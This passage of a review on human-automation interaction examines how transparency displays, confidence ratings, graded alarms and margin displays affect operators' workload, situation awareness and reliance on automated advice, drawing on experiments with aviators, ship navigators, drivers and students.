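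Experts also know things that are not on the screen. In the vehicle task, the map contains every fact needed to find the right answer, so a student can only repeat the Recommender's calculation. An experienced drone operator might know that a forecast is often wrong in a certain valley, or that a sensor tends to fail in the cold. If the display shows that the system relied on that forecast or sensor, the operator has a reason to reject the advice, which no student in these experiments could have had.

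One experiment in van de Merwe's review asked airline pilots to check a system's recommendations for diverting aircraft to other airports. Greater transparency led even these experienced operators to verify the plans less.

The problem may be worse in real working conditions. Students in the vehicle experiments learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, and with an 80%-reliable Recommender they met an error about once every five missions. A ship's officer who received 20 recommendations per watch from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 would meet a wrong recommendation about once in 50 watches, and might never learn whether a rejected recommendation had been sound. If people check less as a system becomes more reliable, operators who use a very reliable system every day may have lower correct rejection rates than the participants in these experiments.

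## When does a transparency display overload its user?

Participants in the vehicle experiments had little to do except judge the Recommender's advice. Pilots and ships' officers have other work to do at the same time, so a display that improves one decision can take attention away from their other tasks. Whether it overloads them depends on how much work it adds compared with how much it saves, and on how busy they are when they have to read it.

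### How a display adds work and saves it

People who monitor several displays look at each in turn, so adding a panel increases the time between looks at any one display. An officer who spends two seconds on each of five displays returns to the radar every 10 seconds. Adding a sixth panel that takes four seconds to read increases this to 14 seconds, so a change on the radar can go unnoticed for longer.

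The new panel also gives the officer one more thing to look at. Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory holds that two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources, such as vision. An officer can listen to the radio while watching the radar, but has to look away from the radar to read the panel. Spoken explanations would let the officer keep watching the radar, but they would interfere with listening to the radio.

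Hiding the panel behind a button keeps the screen clear, but then the operator has to decide whether to press it. The decision is small, but it comes up with every recommendation, and the operator makes it without knowing what the panel would show.

A display can also save more work than it adds. For example, an officer might need to know how close each of six vessels will pass.

| Display | Time for six vessels |
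|---|---|
| Bearings and speeds only, 8 seconds of mental estimation per vessel | 48 seconds |
| Predicted passing distances drawn on the chart, 2 seconds per vessel | 12 seconds |
| The same chart plus a 40-word explanation per vessel, read at 240 words a minute | 72 seconds |

The chart saves 36 seconds because it does the calculation. The explanations add 60 seconds, which is more than the chart saves. They might still be worth reading in open water, but not in the last minute before a turn.

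### Twenty-four Army aviators

A US Army laboratory has published one of the clearest recent warnings against transparency. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, describe an experiment with 24 Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. On a desktop simulator, the aviators did four tasks at once:

- They pressed a matching button when one of four lights came on, before it went out after five seconds.
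- They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target.
- They switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks near a set level.
- They listened for their call sign and retuned the radio as instructed.

Automation could take over any of these tasks and performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better. A control program estimated the aviator's workload from a computer model of the tasks. The program proposed or made a handoff to the automation when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, and back to the aviator when it fell below a lower one.

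Each aviator worked for 10 minutes in each of four conditions, which paired voluntary or forced handoffs with a transparent or opaque display. When handoffs were voluntary, a switch changed colour to suggest one, and the aviator decided whether to make it. When they were forced, the program made the handoff and the aviator could not overrule it. The opaque display had only the automation switches. The transparent display added a panel on the right of the screen with a graph of the aviator's estimated workload and the two thresholds, along with settings that partly controlled how the program made its decisions.

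Vogl and colleagues combined ten ratings, body signals and task scores into one statistical analysis of workload. They concluded that the transparent display raised workload (p = 0.002) and that the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default in Army aviation.

Their published averages are harder to interpret. Higher numbers in this table mean more workload in the first two rows and better performance in the others.

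| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the session (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Workload rating during the session (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Monitoring of the lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
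| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators did not rate their workload significantly higher with the panel, during the session or afterwards. Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency and monitoring of the lights differed significantly between the displays. Vogl and colleagues say the panel made both worse, but their table shows that both were better with it.

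The researchers had reversed the sign of these scores for the analysis, so that larger numbers would always mean more workload. They may later have read the reversed numbers as if they were the originals. Or the table may be mislabeled and the conclusion right. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence that the panel overloaded anyone.

Comprehension scores across both kinds of handoff averaged about 0.78 with the opaque display and 0.70 with the transparent one (p = 0.006). Most of the difference came from forced handoffs, where scores fell from 0.70 to 0.57. In voluntary handoffs, they fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

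This may be partly because one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated. Aviators who had flipped a switch themselves would probably remember doing so. With forced handoffs, they had to notice a switch changing in the lower left corner, and a panel on the right gave them another reason to look elsewhere.

The eye-tracking data fit this account. With the panel on the screen, the aviators looked back at the drifting circle about 19% less often and at the fuel tanks about 12% less often. The panel took some of their attention, but their scores on those two tasks did not change significantly.

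Whether a handoff was voluntary or forced mattered more than the panel did. Comprehension averaged 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, and scores on the radio task were 69 and 44, respectively.

### Was it the transparency or the panel?

The panel was a poor example of a transparency display. It mainly showed the aviators an estimate of how busy they were, which they could already feel, and the rule for starting a handoff. It did not show how well the automation was doing the tasks it had taken over, which an aviator would need to know to decide whether to take one back. The panel was also separate from the tasks, and it stayed open for the whole session.

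The experiment compared this panel with no panel, so it cannot show whether the content, the position or the amount of information lowered comprehension. A fairer test would put the information beside each task. For example, the radio could show the frequency the automation had just selected and the message it was responding to. If comprehension still fell, that would be stronger evidence that transparency itself lowers comprehension.

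### Ship navigators and search teams

A study of experienced ship navigators had more favourable results. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four versions of the display, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

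More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally made their awareness worse, but with more transparency they still understood the system's reasoning well.

When the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand what it had decided and what it planned to do. The researchers therefore advise caution in time-critical work. People who can take as long as they need may slow down, so their workload ratings stay the same. With a fixed deadline, they could run out of time before they finish reading the reasoning.

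Another experiment on ship navigation was less encouraging. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that added layers of information did not improve all three levels of situation awareness equally. Participants preferred the layers that helped them with projection, but the researchers also saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

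In a Virginia Tech dissertation, *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, Wang (2023) varied the amount of detail more systematically. Participants in simulated wilderness searches worked with software that predicted where a lost person might be and planned drone routes. They made decisions about search areas, drone paths and possible sightings.

In Wang's first experiment, people rated the system as more transparent as the display became more detailed, but the rating fell with the most detailed version. Wang calls this the transparency paradox. Trust rose with the first additions of detail and then levelled off.

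Despite the fall in the rating, the most detailed version produced the most accurate decisions, though also the slowest, with a moderate workload. A search planner might accept slower decisions in return for accuracy, but an officer about to hit another ship could not. The fall did not recur in Wang's second experiment, where the most detailed of the fixed displays got the highest transparency rating. More detail may stop helping at some point, but these results do not show where.

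### Why the results differ

The results of the three main experiments differ less than their conclusions do. The aviators and the navigators did not report a higher workload with more transparency, and Wang's most detailed display did not produce the highest workload. The navigators and Wang's participants both needed more time. The results conflict most clearly on comprehension, which fell among the aviators and rose among the navigators.

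*Concurrent tasks* are an obvious but untested explanation. The aviators had four tasks, while the navigators' task was to interpret the display itself, but none of these experiments compared the same display with and without other work. A second task did not make transparency a burden in the later squad member experiment, where people also had to watch for threats.

*Time pressure* has been partly tested. Tatasciore and Loft varied the time allowed for a decision and found that transparency still improved accuracy overall. This is evidence against the idea that any extra detail is harmful when time is short. However, their display used bars and symbols, and a paragraph of text might do worse.

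The *format* of the information probably matters, but no one has isolated its effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that results varied with how far designers had built the information into the main display, but the studies they reviewed also differed in other ways, as did Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments.

The aviators and the navigators were both experienced professionals, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the contrast between them, but familiarity with the task might. The aviators worked with abstract lights and tanks, and had used the panel only in training and short practice runs. The navigators judged encounters between ships. Their display was also developed from observations and interviews with 11 navigators and workshops with five, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. None of these experiments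 compared experts with novices on the same display, but students in the vehicle task benefited more from transparency after practice.

The navigator experiment did test the effect of more complex traffic. In complex traffic, the navigators understood the system better with the extra information, provided they had time to read it. This counts against a simple rule that displays should show less whenever the situation gets harder.

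### Detail on demand or in sequence

If the detail takes too long to read, a designer can let operators open it when they want it. *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) used a simulation with several vehicles to compare this approach with explanations that people had to step through in a fixed sequence.

Letting operators request information increased trust compared with the fixed sequence, and performance and usability stayed the same or improved. This is a good reason not to force operators through every step of an explanation, but it does not show that requests work better than a well-designed display that shows everything at once.

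Showing detail only on request saves attention only in the cases the operator leaves unopened, and errors in those cases can go unnoticed. Suppose a system makes 20 recommendations, two of them wrong, and the detail for each takes 10 seconds to read, or 200 seconds for all 20. If the operator spends one second on each recommendation deciding whether to look, and opens the detail for eight, the total is 100 seconds. But if those eight choices are unrelated to where the errors are, the operator will on average open the detail for fewer than one of the two wrong recommendations.

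On-demand detail depends on people knowing when they need it. In a study by Tatasciore and colleagues, being able to choose whether to see the detail did not make students better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure means showing a short summary first and more detail when the user asks for it or the situation requires it. On the ship's bridge, the display might first show the recommended turn and a ring around each tracked vessel. Clicking on the turn could show which vessels and shallows ruled out the alternatives, and another click could show the predicted distances and their uncertainty.

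The hardest decision is what to put in the first layer. In general, a designer can hide the answers to questions that operators are likely to ask, but not information that would alert them to something they should ask about. For example, the display can hide the reason for a turn, since an officer who is surprised by the turn will think to ask. The rings should always be visible, because an officer who does not know that the system has missed a fishing boat has no reason to ask for a list of tracked vessels.

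Software can also choose the layer. In Wang's second experiment, one display changed its level of detail according to the participant's current trust in the system. Trust grew about as fast as with the most detailed display and levelled off at about the same point, although participants did not see all the detail all the time. This is a promising way to reduce the amount of information on screen. But the software was adjusting trust, not trust calibration, so a display like this could also build trust in an unreliable system.

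### Detail only in certain phases

Vogl and colleagues suggest using transparency displays in training, rehearsal and quieter parts of a flight, and leaving them out when pilots are busiest. They did not test this advice, because their aviators saw either the full panel or none, and demand on them was high throughout.

Pharmer and colleagues explained a decision aid to its users before the task instead of during it. They told 72 students that the aid, which advised them on avoiding another ship in a simulation, weighed passing distance, efficiency and the collision regulations. The students followed its advice more often and performed better than people in an earlier experiment who had no such explanation. However, the earlier aid did not take the regulations into account, so the change in the aid may explain part of the improvement.

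For information that changes during the work, someone or something has to decide when the quiet phase has ended. Vogl and colleagues propose using signals such as eye movements to adjust the display automatically. Their experiment instead used a model based on the scripted tasks, because real-time measurements of the body are still noisy and hard to turn into decisions. A wrong estimate could remove the detail just as the pilot began to read it.

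A simpler rule would change the amount of detail at events the system can identify reliably, such as the start of a landing approach. The pilot would then know in advance when the display would change.

### Two views for air traffic controllers

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes two separate views for people working with Agent Mallard, a rules-based system under development in Britain. Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic. If two aircraft would come too close, it tries manoeuvres from a ranked list, re-simulating the traffic each time, until it finds a plan that keeps every aircraft apart. It also tests each plan against changes in the wind, slow pilot responses and lost radio contact.

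The operating view would show the proposed flight paths, the expected points at which Mallard would issue instructions, instructions ready for the controller's approval, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. The inspection view would show the chain of conditions and actions for each aircraft, and replay how Mallard classified each conflict, which manoeuvre it chose and how the plan changed. Controllers would use the inspection view mainly for training and for reviewing past scenarios, but could open it during work to see the reason for a decision.

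This division suits the time available for each task. A controller can check on the map whether two paths stay apart without reading how Mallard found them. An instructor reviewing the session has time to consider whether a different manoeuvre would have been better. The division may be even more useful for language-model agents, whose traces can be far longer.

Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both views but have not yet tested with controllers whether the views work. One question they leave open is how much information the operating view should show. Controllers have reviewed Mallard's logic and found it broadly familiar, which is encouraging for the logic, but that review did not test the display.

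The operating view may leave out too much. Mallard depends on accurate and current data about the aircraft, and Kent and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the data would carry through to its decisions. Well-separated flight paths would look just as convincing if one aircraft's position were out of date. Marking the age of each position would take little space and give the controller a reason to open the inspection view.

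A test should also include cases Mallard cannot solve. If Mallard finds no safe plan within its search limit, it moves the aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts the controller. The controller then has to take over crowded traffic quickly, possibly after hours of seeing only the operating view. Researchers could measure how long controllers take to understand the situation from each view, and whether they miss other conflicts while reading.

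## Does showing the system's confidence help people decide when to rely on it?

A *confidence display* shows a system's estimate of how likely it is to be right in the present case. It covers a single recommendation, whereas a self-assessment covers whether the system can do a whole task in given conditions. A confidence figure takes about a second to read, so it seems an easy way to help a busy operator decide which advice to check.

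Experiments on confidence displays have had conflicting results. In a 2006 experiment, pilots who could see a decision aid's confidence stalled less often in ice. In a 2024 experiment, students choosing between vehicles made no better decisions with confidence ratings than without them. Much of the conflict may be because the two aids differed greatly in how often their low-confidence advice was right.

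### What calibrated confidence means

A system's confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the system is right. If a collision-avoidance system gives 100 recommendations at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right. A system that gets only 60 right is overconfident, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident.

A calibrated confidence figure can still fail to help people decide when to rely on an AI. If an aid is right 75% of the time and shows "75%" beside every recommendation, the figure is accurate, but the operator cannot use it to pick out the wrong recommendations. To do that, the operator needs the aid to show higher confidence when its advice is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this separation metacognitive sensitivity and shows that an AI with more of it can help people make better decisions.

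People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated confidence figure if its errors are consistent. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help them judge.

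One group worked with an overconfident AI, whose answers were more likely to be wrong than right whenever it reported less than 75% confidence. The group's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 trials to 87% in the last ten. People with an underconfident AI improved about as much. Participants had much more trouble adjusting when the scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% still scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials.

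These participants learned after every trial whether the AI had been right. Such feedback is rare on a ship, so the designer has to calibrate the confidence figure before anyone uses it. This involves grouping past recommendations by confidence and counting how many in each group were right.

People also may not act sensibly on a confidence figure even when it is calibrated. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when a calibrated model's confidence was adjusted using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks and probabilities. But the adjusted number may no longer match the system's real accuracy, which could confuse an operator who tracks how often the system is right.

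### Numbers, words, graphs and symbols

Designers have shown confidence in several ways. The examples in this table are invented.

| Format | Example on a ship's bridge | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "80%" beside the recommended turn | The officer may misunderstand what the percentage refers to |
| Word category | "Highly confident" | People attach different probabilities to the same words |
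| Trend graph | A line showing confidence over the last ten minutes | It takes more space and longer to read |
| Graded alarm | Yellow for a possible collision, red for a likely one | The officer may start to ignore yellow |
| Blurred or faded symbol | A faint outline around a vessel the system may have misidentified | Small differences in confidence are hard to see |

The ambiguity of verbal confidence labels is well documented. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) found that people translated probability phrases from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change into widely varying numbers. A designer can reduce the problem by telling operators what each verbal category means.

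People also disagree about what percentages measure, even though percentages look more precise. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. On a ship's bridge, "80% chance of passing at least half a mile clear" would be harder to misread than "80% confident".

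Few experiments have directly compared formats for showing confidence, and no format has proved generally better. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley (2017, 2019), in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid showed its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

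Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people that compared confidence labels, percentages and bubbles with source information and with no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people perceived the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether its answer was right. People were sceptical about medical answers whichever indicator they saw. The experiment measured perceptions such as trust, so it doesn't show which format leads to the best decisions.

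People's beliefs about a system can also change how they respond to the same confidence level. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) asked 41 students to look for targets in simulated radar images. An automated aid showed its confidence that a target was present as a percentage on a coloured bar. The researchers told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident, students who were told it was advanced reported a target in about 16 of 24 images, compared with about 13 for those who were told it was obsolete.

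High confidence also led to more false alarms. With clear images, students reported a target in 63% of the empty images when the aid was 75% confident, and in 36% when they had no aid. Some of this increase was sensible, because three-quarters of the images with that rating did contain a target, so leaning towards "yes" made students right more often overall.

### Pilots in icing conditions

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and respond to ice in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence, updated throughout the flight.

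Pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The experiment is some of the strongest evidence for confidence displays because the pilots were experienced and the task was realistic.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that the aid's advice was right on 89% of high-confidence trials but only 25% of low-confidence trials. Many pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice. This meant rejecting the occasional correct recommendation, but it was a good rule because three-quarters of that advice was wrong.

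### Two hundred missions with confidence ratings

Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence ratings in the vehicle task with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. Sixty-seven of the students also saw a label on each recommendation, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers told them, accurately, that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. Each label appeared on half of the missions.

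The ratings made no significant difference overall. Students who saw them had a hit rate of 89% and a correct rejection rate of 72%, compared with 88% and 73% for students who did not. Sensitivity, decision time, workload and trust were also about the same in both groups.

However, the students did not ignore the ratings. The next table compares the two kinds of mission for students who saw the ratings. The last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

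| | Somewhat confident (60% right) | Highly confident (90% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 88% |

When the Recommender was highly confident, students decided faster and accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. The confidence label made them more willing to agree but did not significantly change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

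On low-confidence missions, students rejected wrong advice about equally often with low transparency (74%) and high transparency (75%). The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to examine the Recommender's calculations, which would have made the high-transparency display especially useful on these missions.

People sometimes respond even less than this. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer, although this depended considerably on the quality of its explanations.

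### Confidence ratings in ship navigation

Confidence ratings did not help in ship navigation either. In the first of two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, students had the aid explained to them beforehand and saw no ratings. They followed 72% of its turn recommendations, compared with 66% in an earlier study that used a different version of the aid. The difference came mainly from recommendations to break the usual rule and turn left, which students followed 61% of the time instead of 48%. They also accepted less of the aid's wrong advice.

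According to one passage in the article, ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier study, but according to another, the distances were equivalent. The evidence that people followed the advice more is therefore stronger than the evidence that they navigated more safely.

In the second experiment, 56 students used a similar aid, and half saw its confidence as a percentage. Those who saw the percentage followed 75% of the turn recommendations and the others followed 72%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Trust and passing distances did not differ significantly either.

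The percentages were poorly calibrated, as this table shows. The last column combines both groups of students.

| Difficulty of the encounter | Displayed confidence | Advice that was right | Advice that students followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The aid's actual accuracy varied by about 40 percentage points, but its displayed confidence varied by only 15. A student who saw "78%" could not tell that advice with this rating was always right. Displaying a wider range of percentages might have had more effect.

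The ratings may also have been redundant, because the aid was less confident when the choice between left and right was closer, and students could see the ships' positions themselves. A confidence figure is more likely to be useful when it reflects something the operator cannot see, such as a failing sensor.

### When the cue pays

A simple invented example helps explain why confidence can be useful in one task and not in another. Half of an aid's advice comes with high confidence and is right 90% of the time, while the other half comes with low confidence and is right 60% of the time. An operator who accepts all the advice is right 75% of the time.

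If the operator instead accepts the high-confidence advice and decides the low-confidence cases alone, the result depends on how accurate the operator is on those cases.

| Operator's own accuracy on low-confidence cases | Overall accuracy | Change from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | (90 + 70) / 2 = 80% | Gain of 5 points |
| 60% | (90 + 60) / 2 = 75% | None |
| 55% | (90 + 55) / 2 = 72.5% | Loss of 2.5 points |

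Following the cue pays only if the operator is more accurate than the system on the cases it flags. The change in overall accuracy is

share of cases flagged × (operator's accuracy − system's accuracy)

with both accuracies measured on the flagged cases. An average over all cases could be misleading. For example, fog may lower the system's confidence and also make it harder for the officer to judge the other ship's course.

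In the icing study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. If there are two possible answers, a person who always rejects such advice is right 75% of the time without any skill. If half the advice had been low-confidence, accepting all the advice would have given an accuracy of 57%, and rejecting the low-confidence half would have raised it to 82%. The same rule would have lowered accuracy if low-confidence advice had been right 60% of the time, as in the vehicle task, because rejecting it would have been right only 40% of the time.

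If an aid's low-confidence advice is usually wrong, a designer can fix that more directly than by displaying confidence. The software could recommend the other option when there are only two, or withhold its recommendation and show the data when there are more.

In the vehicle experiment, the confidence ratings could have improved students' decisions only slightly, however well they used them. Students who saw no ratings were already checking the advice rather than accepting all of it, and they got about 84% of missions right. In practice missions without an aid, students chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time, which was much better than the Recommender's low-confidence advice. If the students with ratings had accepted all the high-confidence advice and got 82% of the other missions right, they would have reached 86%. They actually reached about 85%.

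People may also misjudge whether they are better than the system. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only about 50% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every answer, if the AI matched its past record. The more confident people were in their own first answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI. To decide when to rely on the system, people also need to know their own accuracy, which a confidence display leaves out. Training could show operators how often they are right, without help, on the kinds of cases the system flags.

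### Graded alarms

An alarm system can show its confidence by having more than one level of alert. Designers often set the threshold of a single-level alarm low to avoid missing a real problem, which produces many false alarms. Operators then respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. A graded alarm uses different alerts for likely problems and possible ones.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested three alarm systems with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers the alarm system had flagged. They had five seconds for each decision and no other information about the container. Each system raised 68 alerts for 100 containers but divided them differently.

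| Alarm system | Alert | Alerts that were genuine | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, and Wiczorek and colleagues regard missing a faulty container as the more serious error for safety.

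The extra stage may not explain the four-stage system's advantage. Students treated its yellow alerts almost exactly like the green light for a sound container. A two-stage alarm with a higher threshold might therefore have worked as well, and the researchers planned to test this.

These results fit the reliance calculation. In the three-stage system, ignoring a yellow alert was right 71% of the time, even though the students knew nothing about the container. As with the low-confidence icing advice, the grade alone changed which response was better.

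Showing confidence can also save time by helping people choose which alerts to check. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, let some participants check alerts against the raw data while they did a second task. Checking improved their responses to alerts from both two-stage and graded alarms, but it made them worse at the second task only with two-stage alarms. Overall results were best when participants had graded alarms and could check the alerts.

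However, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that graded alarms had no advantage when checking became harder. Still, Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that divided attention may partly explain why graded alarms have done better than the ratings in the vehicle task, where students had no other work.

Showing more levels of confidence can even make people less accurate if the aid is already very accurate. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared two-stage and four-stage alarms in a simulated baggage search for forbidden items. When the aid was 90% reliable, participants were less accurate with the four-stage alarm than with the two-stage one. With the four-stage alarm, they were also less accurate than the aid alone (d′ of 1.87 against 2.56). They may have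 overruled uncertain advice that was better than their own judgement. Only six people used the aid at that level of reliability, so the finding needs repeating with a much larger group.

### A heartbeat on the dashboard

In a self-driving car, the purpose of showing confidence is to tell the driver when to stop doing something else and watch the road, since there is usually no recommendation to accept or reject.

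*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while the driver did a visual search task on a tablet. For half of the drivers, a dashboard display showed an animated heart and its rate in beats per minute. As fog thickened, the rate rose from 50 to 140, and the display flashed red for half a second at each increase. Near the end, in thick fog, the car prompted the driver to take control seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

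Drivers with the display avoided the crash by a wider margin. At the closest point, they were 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others, and they swerved less sharply. They did not react significantly faster to the request, but they had been looking at the road more as the fog thickened, which seems to explain the advantage. They also answered more questions about the traffic correctly in a test halfway through the drive.

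Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but only the drivers with the display trusted the car less as visibility fell. Students in the ship experiment were already looking at the encounter when the confidence figure appeared, whereas the drivers were looking at a tablet. Even a signal about something they could see for themselves could therefore be useful if it drew their attention back to the road.

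Drivers reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks with the display, even when visibility was good. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heart, and several disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues tested only one takeover per driver and presented the fog in the same order to everyone.

An earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013), which used seven bars to show the car's uncertainty, had a more favourable result. As Kunze and colleagues describe it, drivers who saw the bars spent more time on other tasks and still took over from the car faster. The difference suggests that showing uncertainty doesn't always demand extra effort from drivers. A peripheral display, which people can notice without looking straight at it, may reduce that effort. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of variables for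 the communication of uncertainties using peripheral awareness displays*, had begun to investigate such displays because existing visual ones required drivers to keep checking for changes.

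## How can a system show that it is near the edge of what it can do?

The beating heart on the dashboard showed drivers that fog was making the car less reliable, but not how much more fog the car could handle. A *margin display* shows a quantity the system depends on next to the value at which the system can no longer cope, so the operator can see the gap and how fast it is closing. Designers can build one whenever they can measure or estimate the gap.

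### Physical margins

Some limits are physical. An autopilot can apply only so much force to the controls, brakes can slow a car only so quickly, and a sensor can detect objects only so far away.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car a set time behind the vehicle ahead by adjusting the throttle and brakes. Suppose it can brake at 0.28 g at most, or about 2.75 metres per second squared. If the car is a distance d behind a slower vehicle travelling at constant speed, and is closing the gap at speed v, the braking needed to avoid a collision is v²/2d. This table gives the results for a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

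| Gap | Braking needed (m/s²) | Share of the system's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.7 | 61% |
| 20 m | 2.5 | 91% |
| 15 m | 3.3 | 121% |

Closing the first 10 metres uses another 30 percentage points of capacity, and closing the next 5 uses 30 more. A driver looking at the road would find it hard to judge when the system runs out of braking power, but a bar with a mark at 100% would show it.

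Two limits can also combine. Suppose fog lets the sensor detect a stopped vehicle no more than 50 metres ahead. At 20 metres per second, a car with the same brakes needs 73 metres to stop, so it is beyond its limit even if the road is empty. A useful display would show the highest speed at which the car can stop within the distance its sensor covers, here about 16.6 metres per second (60 km/h).

### Making the limits of cruise control visible

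Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested a margin display with 24 drivers in a simulator. They modelled the cruise control on a 2004 Mercedes-Benz system and gave it the 0.28 g braking limit. Half the drivers had a dashboard screen showing a yellow shape that combined three values. The shape sank as the gap to the vehicle ahead, measured in seconds of travel, shrank. It grew taller as the time to a collision fell, and wider as the closing speed rose. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the car was catching up, and a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead was pulling away.

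Dashed lines marked the limits of the cruise control. If the shape spread past them, the system had reached its maximum braking. The researchers pointed out the lines to the drivers but did not explain what they meant.

In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked harder than the cruise control could match. Drivers without the display took longer to respond as these failures became more severe, while drivers with it responded about equally fast to all of them. Drivers without the display had five collisions, and those with it had none (p = 0.025). Drivers with the display also braked in response to more of the failures.

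Watching the shape did not seem to overload the drivers, who also had to listen to messages about restaurants and answer questions. In the rain, those with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 for the others. The drivers with the display were no less accurate. In traffic, the difference in response time was similar but just missed statistical significance.

The display did not help when rain interrupted the sensor. Most drivers chose not to use the cruise control in heavy rain, so the experiment recorded few failures there. The design was also weaker, because the shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier and froze whenever the sensor lost the vehicle ahead. Seppelt and Lee suspected that the fading made the freezing harder to notice. A more basic problem is that the shape's position came from the failing sensor, so drivers lost the measurement of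 the gap just when the car might be speeding up towards the vehicle ahead.

The experiment probably exaggerates how quickly people notice such failures. Up to 44 occurred in a 20-minute drive, and drivers had instructions to stay 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, which made any change in the gap more noticeable. But both groups had the same instructions, so the instructions do not explain the difference between them.

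### A continuous display or a late alarm?

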